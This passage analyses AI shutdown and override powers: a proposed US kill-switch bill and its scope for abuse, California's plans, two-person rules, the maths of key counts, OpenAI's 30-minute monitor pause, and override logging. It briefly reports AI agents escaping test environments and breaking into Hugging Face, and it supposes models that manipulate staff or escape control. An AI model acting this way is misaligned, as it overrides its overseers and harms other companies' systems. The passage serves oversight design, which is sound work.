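Suppose an administration wants to punish an AI company whose chief executive has criticised the president, and orders it to shut down its main model a month before an election. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to identify an incident and defend the response as proportionate. Congress would receive a report, so members of the opposing party could question officials about it. Judges could also examine the order.

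The other restraints are weaker. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement, and the president appoints all three. The petition for reconsideration would go to the Secretary who issued the order. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress and does not require the Secretary to publish the order or give the company reasons. Nonpublic information from companies would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so journalists might be unable to find out how serious the incident was.

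The government would also benefit from delay, because the order would have no expiry date and the appeals court would have no deadline for its ruling. The court could presumably suspend the order in the meantime, but judges often defer to the government on national security. Even if the company won after six weeks, the election would be over and some customers might have moved to a competitor. The bill provides no penalty for an official who issued the order dishonestly.

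The bill's description of the right to court review mentions only the company. After the June order, a customer went to court. A business that depended on the model might have less reason to trust the developer to sue on its behalf, since the developer might prefer to settle quietly with the government.

An order could also target one of the company's customers. The company must be able to suspend an account that the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of another incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. After an incident, a dishonest Secretary could try to use this power against a newspaper or campaign group that used the model. Proportionality should rule this out unless the account was connected to the incident. But the order would mainly harm the customer, and the company might not think one account worth a lawsuit.

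An administration can also show favouritism by doing nothing. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order after an incident, so an administration could shut down a critic's model and ignore the same behaviour in a supporter's. The duty to report to Congress begins only with an order, so protecting a friendly company would leave even less of a record than attacking a hostile one. The bill also gives nobody a right to challenge a failure to act.

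### Other American proposals and Britain's refusal

Another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is not law, but Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of it on 19 November 2026. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, it would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Officials could then act earlier than under the AI Kill Switch Act, before an incident had happened, which could save lives if a model was about to cause one. They would also have to predict harm, and a court would find it harder to check a prediction than an event.

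California is considering a shutdown power of its own. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told a state agency to advise by 16 November on whether it would be feasible and effective to require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually checking that the switch worked. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024.

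California published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies should have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

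Under the recommendations, the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This condition, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks, could be a useful safeguard because officials would have to ask first and the company would have a chance to choose a narrower measure. But the June dispute shows how easily the two sides can disagree about whether the company refused. The White House said Anthropic had refused to cooperate, while Anthropic said nobody had genuinely asked it to. A law with this condition would need to require a written request that described the problem and allowed a realistic time to respond.

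The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A report that arrives after two weeks is of little use to an official deciding whether to stop a system that is still causing harm. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom in January, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

State officials have political interests too. Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, attacked Trump when he announced the recommendations. According to the executive order, California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, so a state order could interrupt services used across the country and abroad. If both California and the federal government had shutdown powers, a company could face pressure from two rival administrations. But a state that could act alone would reduce the risk that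 a president would protect a friendly company.

In September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The objection in the article's headline is that Britain would still be exposed to superintelligent systems created in the United States. This is a fair point about the reach of national law, since a British order could close a data centre in Britain or perhaps block British users but could not directly stop a model running in Texas. It is a weaker reason for having no shutdown power at all, because a dangerous system might also run on computers in Britain.

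### The case for a legal shutdown power

Supporters argue that AI systems have already escaped their developers' control. California's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. In most such cases, the developer has good reason to stop the system without a government order. The power to order a shutdown matters when the developer does not know what its system is doing, or would lose too much money by stopping it.

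Export controls are poorly suited to that kind of emergency because they restrict what foreigners can obtain. An agent that has escaped inside an American company may be attacking American computers on instructions from American staff, and an order barring foreign users would leave it running. If Fable 5 had been attacking hospitals by itself, the June order would have stopped it only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

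Officials may have no better power available, given Colgan and colleagues' doubts about cutting off a data centre's electricity. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, says no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring this ability. The poll is weaker evidence of support for government orders, since a voter could want every AI system to have an off switch without wanting the president to control it.

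Anthropic objected to the June order, but it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that independent assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

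### The case against

Critics object that nobody has defined what counts as an emergency. Klaassen and Frazier write that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI makes a similar complaint about California's term "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger". Both terms are matters of judgement, and without set criteria an official has to invent some under pressure.

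Clear thresholds have drawbacks too. A rule that allowed a shutdown only after ten deaths would be easy to apply, but the shutdown would come too late for the first ten victims. Lawmakers could allow a short, limited order on reasonable suspicion and require firmer evidence to extend it. California's plans may prove more precise than their summary. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said the full report gives detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

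A second objection is that a government will use the power against companies it dislikes. The R Street Institute argues that the June order gave any later administration a tool to use against a lab that becomes "inconvenient", without having to prove harm. This is a criticism of an improvised order, so it could equally support a statute with stricter conditions.

The danger that worries foreign customers is harder to remove by legislation. If the European benefits office had built its screening tool on Fable 5, it would have lost the model late on a Friday night because of an American dispute in which it had no part. CEPA concludes that the United States had shown access to AI to be a "foreign policy lever", and R Street calls the episode an advertisement for other countries to build their own models. Neither gives figures on customers who left, so the size of the effect is unknown. An American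 statute with good procedures might reassure American companies more than foreign customers, who would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

Critics also warn that a required switch would give hackers a backdoor, but that danger depends mainly on how the company builds and protects the switch, not on who may order its use.

### Whether a statute would widen or narrow the scope for abuse

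The answer depends on what officials could do without the statute. The June order shows that they could already do a great deal.

| | Order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the technology | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Decision | Commerce Department, without interagency review | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
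| Scope | Foreign nationals' access | Any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown |
| Publicity | Private letter, which Anthropic disclosed | Notice to users where practicable and a report to Congress |
| Court challenge | A customer sued, arguing that Commerce had no such power | The company may petition a named appeals court |

The bill would require better procedures than Commerce followed, but it would also let the government order things that export controls do not clearly allow. Commerce had to claim that it was regulating exports. Under the bill, the Secretary could openly order a company to stop serving Americans too, and the company could no longer argue that the government lacked that power.

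A bigger problem is that the bill would leave the existing powers in place, with no clause preventing Commerce from sending another is-informed letter. Although an administration acting in good faith might use the new procedure because it is clearer, one acting in bad faith could choose whichever procedure had fewer restraints in a given case. As drafted, the bill would therefore add to the formal powers available for abuse, even though an order under it would face more checks than the June order did.

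A law from Congress that set a specific procedure for stopping an AI model might still narrow the improvised powers indirectly, because a court might be less willing to let officials avoid that procedure by stretching export law. But a judge could also decide that the two laws serve different purposes and that both apply.

Congress could make the new procedure the only way to order a domestic AI service to shut down. It could also require real or imminent serious harm for every loss-of-control order, and make each order lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. A company facing a vindictive order would then lose a week of business instead of waiting indefinitely for a ruling. The government could still act at once in a real emergency, and would have a week to gather evidence. A statute with these limits would probably leave less room for abuse than present law does. Requiring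 several officials to agree to an order could reduce the risk of abuse further.

Even a strict statute would do little to prevent threats. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models. A company that delays a release after such a warning has received no order, so it has nothing to appeal and Congress gets no report. Companies would have less reason to heed such a warning if they knew that officials could not lawfully carry it out, which is another reason to limit the old powers when creating a new one.

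## Who may override, and how many people must agree

An organisation can prevent some wrongful overrides by limiting who can make them or by requiring a second person to agree. But these limits can also delay an honest overseer who needs to correct or stop the system quickly. How strict they should be depends on whether a wrongful override or a late one would do more harm.

### Access controls from computer security

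Organisations already use such limits to protect other computer systems. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, includes the principle of least privilege: giving people only the access they need for their work. A caseworker at the benefits office needs to change outputs in her own files, but not to change a cousin's file in another district, halt the whole system or edit its settings. Permissions can also be too narrow, as in the Norwegian hospital where staff routinely used emergency access.

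Separation of duties divides tasks so that one person cannot do serious harm without help. For example, NIST says the people who manage access rights should not also manage the audit logs. An office can apply the same idea to stopping an AI system. The manager who runs the screening system may be reluctant to halt it if her bosses judge her by how many applications it processes, so someone outside her team should also be able to stop it. She should usually keep that power too, because she may be the first to see a fault.

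Under dual authorisation, or the two-person rule, a command takes effect only after two authorised people approve it. NIST recommends this as a protection against insiders but leaves each organisation to decide which commands require it. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety requires an immediate response.

Requiring two people for every override would probably be a mistake at the benefits office. The data-labelling experiment found that people correct fewer errors when a correction takes more effort. If the extra step led caseworkers to skip a fifth of their 125 yearly corrections, the office would have 25 more errors a year, and the rule would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 25 bad overrides a year. The rule might also breach Article 14 if the second approver were often away.

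A rule that more than one person must agree is easier to defend if it covers only a few high-risk overrides. The Allegheny County hotline had such a rule, and its staff still rejected wrong scores more often than correct ones.

The catalogue also describes an "audited override", its term for break-glass access. Organisations should allow it only under conditions set in advance, such as a threat to human life. Combined with a two-person rule, it would let one person stop a dangerous system when nobody else can be reached. A person could falsely claim an emergency, so the safeguard depends on someone reviewing each use afterwards.

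### Powers of different sizes

An office can also give some people broader powers than others. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), which studies organisations whose members vote on how to run blockchain services, classifies emergency powers by what they affect, how someone activates them, how long they last and whether others can reverse them. It warns against equating a narrow power to pause with an unrestricted power to change the software.

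Some AI products already offer such choices. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account. The benefits office could let any caseworker halt a single file but allow only a few senior staff to halt the entire account.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) also proposes time limits, for automated systems that control a city's power, buildings and traffic.

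| Power | Who holds it | When they may use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality pass a set threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community members | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

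In each case the system switches to a fallback that engineers have already tested, such as fixed timings for traffic lights. The person using the power decides whether to trigger the fallback but cannot choose what it does. This makes the power harder to abuse than a general power to replace the system's output, because an official who wanted to favour one neighbourhood could not set new timings for its lights.

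In Mushkani's traffic simulation, which used only synthetic data, the fallback cut pedestrians' median wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added 6 seconds to the average vehicle delay. The result suggests that a well-chosen fallback can help the people a system neglects, but it provides no evidence about whether officials would use the power promptly or honestly.

A possible objection to graded powers is that a narrow stop may fail to contain the problem. The best available data come from blockchain services, where thieves exploit software flaws and operators try to freeze the stolen money. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) checked the details of 52 emergency interventions. Those aimed at particular accounts or features contained 43.5 per cent of the threatened losses on average, against 40.4 per cent for those that halted a whole service or network.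 The targeted interventions were also slightly faster, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 114.

These differences are small, and operators presumably chose narrow stops when the problem looked narrow. One case also supports the objection. In November 2025, the company Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5 per cent of the funds were lost because the thief could still authorise transfers through an account nobody had frozen.

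### The two-person check in Article 14(5)

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

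Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system to recognise banned fans. If the system matches a visitor to a banned fan, two guards must confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away, but one guard can reject the match alone. The rule therefore restricts acting on the system's output but lets any one overseer override that output.

If each guard accepts 75 per cent of wrong matches and they judge independently, requiring both to accept a match reduces that to about 56 per cent. But if each also rejects 10 per cent of correct matches, the stadium will miss 19 per cent of the banned fans the system recognises. This trade-off is sensible if wrongly accusing someone is worse than letting a banned fan in. Requiring two people to agree to an override would have the opposite effect, because it would make the system's mistakes harder to reject.

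Article 14(5) and a two-person rule for overrides also stop different crimes. A banned fan can get past Article 14(5) by bribing one guard to reject a match, since the guard needs nobody's agreement to do so. A two-person rule for overrides wouldn't stop a fraud ring from bribing a caseworker to approve forged payslips, because the caseworker isn't overriding the system. An office worried about both crimes would need a second person to check some approvals as well as some overrides.

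*Recital 73*, guidance in the Act's preamble, makes the requirement fairly light. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks automatically. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. This is practical, but two colleagues at the same desk may not judge independently. If the second guard sees that the first has already clicked "confirm", she may simply agree. The provider could prevent that by hiding the first answer until the second guard has given hers.

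The requirement applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless an EU or national law exempts them on the ground that it would be disproportionate. But a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, as it did the man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. The best reason for an exemption is that an officer may be alone and have to act at once. A narrower exemption could meet that need by letting one officer hold a person briefly while a colleague elsewhere checks the match.

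### How many keys a stop should need

The case for a two-person rule is stronger for a stop button that affects every applicant than for an ordinary override. Suppose five people at the benefits office hold a key to the button. Independently of the others, each has a 1 per cent chance per year of using the key wrongfully and an 80 per cent chance of being available in an emergency.

If one key is enough, a wrongful stop happens when at least one holder misuses a key, and the office fails to stop the system in an emergency only when all five are unavailable:

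Wrongful use: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Failure to stop: 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

If the button needs two keys, a wrongful stop takes at least two wrongdoers, so we also subtract the chance that there is exactly one. The office now fails to stop the system if nobody is available or only one person is:

Wrongful use: 1 − 0.99⁵ − (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.1%

Failure to stop: 0.2⁵ + (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.67%

| Keys needed | Wrongful use, per year | Failure to stop, per emergency |
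|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.67% |
| Three | 0.001% | 5.8% |

The second key makes wrongful use about 50 times less likely and failure about 21 times more likely, but comparing these ratios is misleading because the risk of wrongful use was much larger to begin with. With one emergency a year, the second key lowers the risk of wrongful use by 4.8 percentage points and raises the risk of failure by 0.64 points. It is worthwhile unless a failed stop does more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a wrongful one. If emergencies happen once a decade, that threshold rises to 75. A third key lowers the risk of wrongful use by only another 0.1 points and raises the risk of failure by about 5 points, so it would rarely be worth having.

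This leaves out the time it takes to find the second person. Suppose a wrongful stop does 1,000 units of harm, and requiring a second approval prevents an average of 48 units a year. If there is one emergency a year and the second approval takes ten minutes, the wait does more harm than the requirement prevents when the emergency causes more than 4.8 units per minute. A benefits office might stay below that level, but a factory robot could easily exceed it.

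In the blockchain data, wider agreement took longer. Elem and Talmon found that a fixed group of key-holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident and a delegated committee 60 to 90 minutes, while a vote of the members took days or weeks. Some of the key-holder groups needed one signature and others several, so the figures do not show how much time a second signature adds. The committees also contained a larger share of the losses than the key-holders did, 54.4 against 38 per cent. The fastest arrangement was therefore not clearly the most effective, although there were only nine committee cases and they may have been easier.

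### Why key-holders are not independent

The 0.1 per cent figure assumes that the key-holders act independently. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each year that two of them conspire, the chance of wrongful use under the two-key rule rises to about 0.6 per cent, mostly because of conspiracies. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Having software pick the second person at random also helps, because it would pick a conspirator's accomplice from the other four only one time in four, whereas a conspirator allowed to choose would pick the accomplice every time.

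A two-key rule does little to restrain the head of an office who can order any two key-holders to turn their keys. The same problem would arise if Congress required two cabinet members to agree to a shutdown order, since the president appoints both. A second key-holder outside the chain of command, such as a judge, would be a better check on political misuse, though probably a slower one.

If key-holders lend each other their passwords, as staff at the Norwegian hospital trusts did, one person can supply both approvals without conspiring with anyone. If each of the five knows a colleague's password, the chance of wrongful use returns to 4.9 per cent, even though the log records approvals from two people.

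Deference is harder to prevent because only the person asking needs to be dishonest. If the second key-holder refused only 13.6 per cent of improper requests, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, wrongful use would be about 4.2 per cent, only slightly lower than with one key. A colleague would probably examine a request to halt every payment more closely than the testers examined a routine prompt, because such a request is unusual. But a wrongdoer can also ask each colleague in turn. If each of the four has a 10 per cent chance of approving without looking, the chance that at least one will is 34 per cent. The system should therefore show each refusal to the other key-holders, and the person asking should have to give a reason and evidence that the second key-holder can check.

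Availability is not independent either, because a public holiday or a failed phone network could put all five key holders out of reach at once. If the chance of that is 2 per cent, the failure rate rises to about 2 per cent with one key and 2.7 per cent with two. The office would then gain more from adding a second means of contact than from dropping the two-key rule.

### One person to pause, two to shut down or restart

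An office can set different rules for different actions. It could let one person pause the system for an hour, but require two people to keep it off for longer or to restart it. One person could then stop the system quickly in an emergency, but a lone wrongdoer could not order a long shutdown.

Liqwid, a blockchain lending service, adopted a similar arrangement. Elem and Talmon describe a 2024 proposal that gave its core team a kill switch requiring one signature, meant to halt part of the service within 5 to 15 minutes if its price data failed. A separate group could also pause the service, but needed four signatures.

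*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a plan for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would carry out the instruction and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Precedents include Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

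If every staff member can pause the project, some wrongful pauses are almost certain. With 500 staff, each with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly pausing it in a given year, the project should expect five wrongful pauses a year and has a less than 1 per cent chance of having none. If each lasts an hour, the project loses five hours a year, which is a small loss if a single justified pause might prevent a disaster. The same policy would be reckless if any of the 500 could shut the project down for a month. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the risk of sabotage and considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but thinks this might be too slow if an AI system could escape control within minutes or hours.

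The designers must also decide what happens if the hour ends and nobody has found a second key-holder. If the system restarts by itself, a dangerous fault could still do harm. If it stays off until two people agree to restart it, one angry employee can still cause a long shutdown. In the five-person example, the other four would be unable to supply two keys promptly in about 2.7 per cent of cases, so such a shutdown would usually be short. The office should also prevent the same person from pausing the system again as soon as colleagues restart it.

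Restarting a system should require more than one person's agreement, because managers will be under pressure to resume before anyone has found the fault. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the technical team must first present the project's board with evidence that continuing would be safe. The benefits office could have a second person confirm that the repair worked on a sample of files. This rule suits systems that are safe while they are off, but a driverless taxi stopped on a level crossing needs one remote operator who can move it immediately.

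### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a different safeguard after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes automated monitors that look for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the company's safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

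The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) when either involves tools and the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. Since August it has also covered all other tool use by Astra, a more advanced model.

Under this rule, responders who are unsure must stop the activity. If they needed proof of danger first, they might wait too long. The rule may also make it easier for an individual to halt an expensive training run, since they can point to the policy, much as Kentucky's judges could point to an official recommendation. The drawback is more needless pauses. Suppose five of 100 alarms are real, and responders can rule out 90 of the 95 false ones in time. They will then pause ten activities, five of them needlessly.

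Half an hour is also a long time if an agent is already attacking another company. OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes after its monitors detect the activity, so the pause could come an hour after the first sign even if everyone keeps to schedule. The company told Axios that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. An hour's delay would have mattered little there, but a faster attack could be over within that hour.

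The published procedure does not specify whether one team can order a pause if the other two disagree. Requiring all three to agree would undermine the rule, because a research team eager to finish its experiment could block the pause by disputing the alarm. The safest reading is that any one team may pause the activity and all three must agree before it resumes.

The pause also depends on people doing what the company expects. If the alert reaches no one, the activity continues, whereas a timer could halt it automatically after 30 minutes. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI already uses automatic stops on a smaller scale. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for customers that can end a single conversation when it detects a possible problem, and cautions that the system sometimes flags legitimate activity. A false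 alarm there interrupts one customer's work, but one in OpenAI's own research could halt a training run that many people depend on.

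## Recording, reviewing and penalising overrides

Requiring a second person's approval delays every override, including urgent ones. Checking overrides afterwards avoids the delay but requires a record. At the benefits office, a useful record would show what the system recommended, what the caseworker decided, who she was and why she disagreed.

### What the AI Act requires in the log

The AI Act does not expressly require most of this. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article does not mention overrides or the reasons for them. A provider could reasonably count overrides as relevant events, since a sudden rise in them may be the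 first sign of a fault, and a regulator might insist on this reading.

Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum log contents. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. In the stadium example, the log would identify the two guards who checked a match, but the list does not mention what each decided or why.

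Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26(6). Six months may be too short to catch misconduct. If a caseworker clears her cousin's fraud flag in January and an auditor arrives in September, the log entry may already have been deleted. However, the office would struggle to argue that six months suits a system meant to detect fraud.

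These duties also cover only logs the AI system itself generates. If the caseworker changes the decision in separate payment software, the screening tool's log may contain only a recommendation to investigate.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, but does not mention monitoring the people who oversee it. Under Article 26(10) in the European Commission's text, police who use biometric identification on recorded footage must also document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. Even then, the Act does not expressly require a record of an officer's decision to reject a match.

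*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. A complete log of the system's behaviour could still omit whether a caseworker had opened the file.

### The Spanish guideline and the draft European standards

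Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends in its guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025) that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. An auditor could then find every override by comparing the two. The guideline does not recommend recording the person's reason, and it is not legally binding.

Technical standards may eventually settle what providers have to record. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies had planned one document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but now have separate drafts for logging and oversight.

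The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Like Article 12, its table of contents mentions the people involved in a review only under remote biometric identification. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft on human oversight, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and accepted comments until 7 October. That draft has sections on retrospective review, testing for automation bias, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs.

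An international draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), would come closer to covering overrides because it lists manual interventions among the events that can trigger a log entry. It had reached its final draft stage by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), but neither logging standard was finished. The European version's catalogue entry gives a publication date of June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

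### How banks track overrides of credit scores

Banks have long recorded overrides, because loan officers can overrule credit scores. A bank normally refuses applicants who score below a set cut-off. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) calls an override low-side if it treats an applicant more favourably than the algorithm did, such as by approving someone below the cut-off, and high-side if it treats an applicant less favourably, such as by refusing someone above it.

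A combined override rate doesn't show how many overrides were approvals below the cut-off and how many were refusals above it. Suppose two loan officers each handle 1,000 applications, 300 of them below the cut-off. The first approves 30 of those 300 and refuses 70 of the 700 above it. The second approves 100 below the cut-off and refuses nobody above it. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but the second has approved a third of the applicants the bank meant to refuse.

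In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told those banks to classify overrides by reason. Its *Credit Scoring Models* described three kinds: policy overrides follow a special rule set by management, informational overrides rest on facts missing from the model, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". The OCC expected managers to know how many of each kind their staff made and how well the resulting loans performed.

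A bank can do this by giving each kind of override a reason code. If loans approved on intuition default unusually often, managers can forbid intuitive overrides and still allow the other two kinds. The benefits office could use similar codes to distinguish overrides made because a caseworker has seen the namesake's salary record from those made just because the caseworker finds an applicant convincing.

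The OCC also told banks to set maximum override rates and watch them closely, partly to learn whether a model was missing important factors, so a high rate was a reason to examine the model as well as the staff. BankersOnline, a trade website, says in an undated answer that OCC examiners informally used a limit of 10 per cent and would look for discrimination above it. The figure was not in their written procedures, and the OCC's bulletin says that whether a rate is excessive depends on the product.

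Banks can judge low-side overrides by whether the borrowers repay, but they never see whether refused applicants would have repaid. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of a 2007 manual for examiners of credit card lenders, explains that model developers fill this gap with assumptions, because lending to everyone just to improve a model would cost too much. Bail judges face the same problem, but at the benefits office a second caseworker can often establish from the documents whether a refused family was entitled to the money.

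On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new joint guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin and its appendix on overrides. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that agency's main earlier guidance on the subject.

The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. So the old rules remain a useful model for the benefits office, but they no longer reflect what American supervisors demand. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons, so a bank needs to know why an officer made a high-side override.

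### Monitoring one overseer's override rate

Suppose the benefits office has 50 caseworkers who each handle 200 cases a year, and they override the system in 10 per cent of cases on average. Even if they all had the same tendency to override, chance would give some of them higher rates than others. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

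About 95 per cent of caseworkers should fall within two standard errors of the average, which is between 5.8 and 14.2 per cent, or 12 to 28 overrides. A manager should look at the files of anyone outside this range, but being outside it proves nothing, because two or three of 50 caseworkers will be there each year by chance. If the manager disciplined everyone outside the range, most of those punished might have done nothing unusual.

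A caseworker inside the range may also be dishonest. One who would normally override 20 of 200 cases could sell eight more overrides and still be inside the range, at 14 per cent. The range is wide because 200 cases is a small sample. With 2,000 cases, it would narrow to between 8.7 and 11.3 per cent, but then a harmless difference in judgement could put someone outside it.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets similar cases. Suppose caseworkers override 8 per cent of ordinary recommendations but 40 per cent of those involving applicants who share a name with someone else. A caseworker with 150 ordinary files and 50 namesake files would be expected to make about 12 overrides in the first group and 20 in the second, a combined rate of 16 per cent. That rate is normal for her files, although it looks suspicious when compared with the office average.

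The same adjustment can reveal a problem with a caseworker whose override rate looks normal. For this mix of files, two standard errors give a range of about 11 to 21 per cent. A caseworker with these files and an override rate of 10 per cent matches the office average but falls below that range, and may be letting many wrong flags stand.

Adjusting for case mix works only for differences the office knows about and has recorded. Assigning files at random is more reliable where it is practical, because it balances the unknown differences too. Neither method reveals a fault shared by the whole office. When ICE supervisors began rejecting far more recommendations to release people in 2017, comparing each supervisor with the average would have missed most of the change, because the average had moved. The office should therefore also compare its current override rate with its past rate and look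 for an explanation when the rate changes.

### Laux's proposal to institutionalise distrust

Johann Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that institutions should expect overseers to fail. Overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and the AI Act gives little guidance on how to make them effective. Democracies have a similar problem with officials, and deal with it by limiting their power and making them answerable to others. Laux draws six principles from this tradition, and the table suggests how the benefits office might apply them.

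| Principle | Possible rule at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office explains why it relies on overseers and shows that they reduce errors |
| Periodical mandates | A caseworker's right to override expires after a year unless the office renews it |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide whether to keep the system off for a long time |
| Limited competence | Caseworkers can change outputs but not the log or the system's settings |
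| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can challenge an override before an independent body |
| Transparency | The office publishes its override rates and the results of its audits |

Because such rules apply to everyone, the office doesn't have to decide in advance whom to suspect. They also address the gap that Sterz and colleagues found in Article 14, which contains almost nothing about overseers' intentions. But Laux proposed them as design principles and did not test whether offices that follow them make fewer errors. Some of the rules also have drawbacks. Replacing overseers regularly would disrupt corrupt relationships, but it would also remove experienced people, who resisted wrong advice best in the mammogram study.

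Laux also distinguishes oversight in which a decision needs a person's input from oversight in which a person only steps in to correct the system. In the second case, a missed override may leave no human action to record, so reviewers who examine only overrides would never find it.

### Random re-review and planted errors

To find missed overrides, the office has to review decisions in which the caseworker agreed with the system. Suppose it chooses 5 per cent of its 10,000 decisions at random and has a second caseworker decide them without seeing the system's recommendation or the first caseworker's answer. If overseers catch only 25 per cent of the system's errors, 375 errors remain and about 19 should appear in the sample. About five should appear if overseers catch 80 per cent, which leaves 100 errors. The office could learn from these 500 files whether its confidence in its overseers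 was justified.

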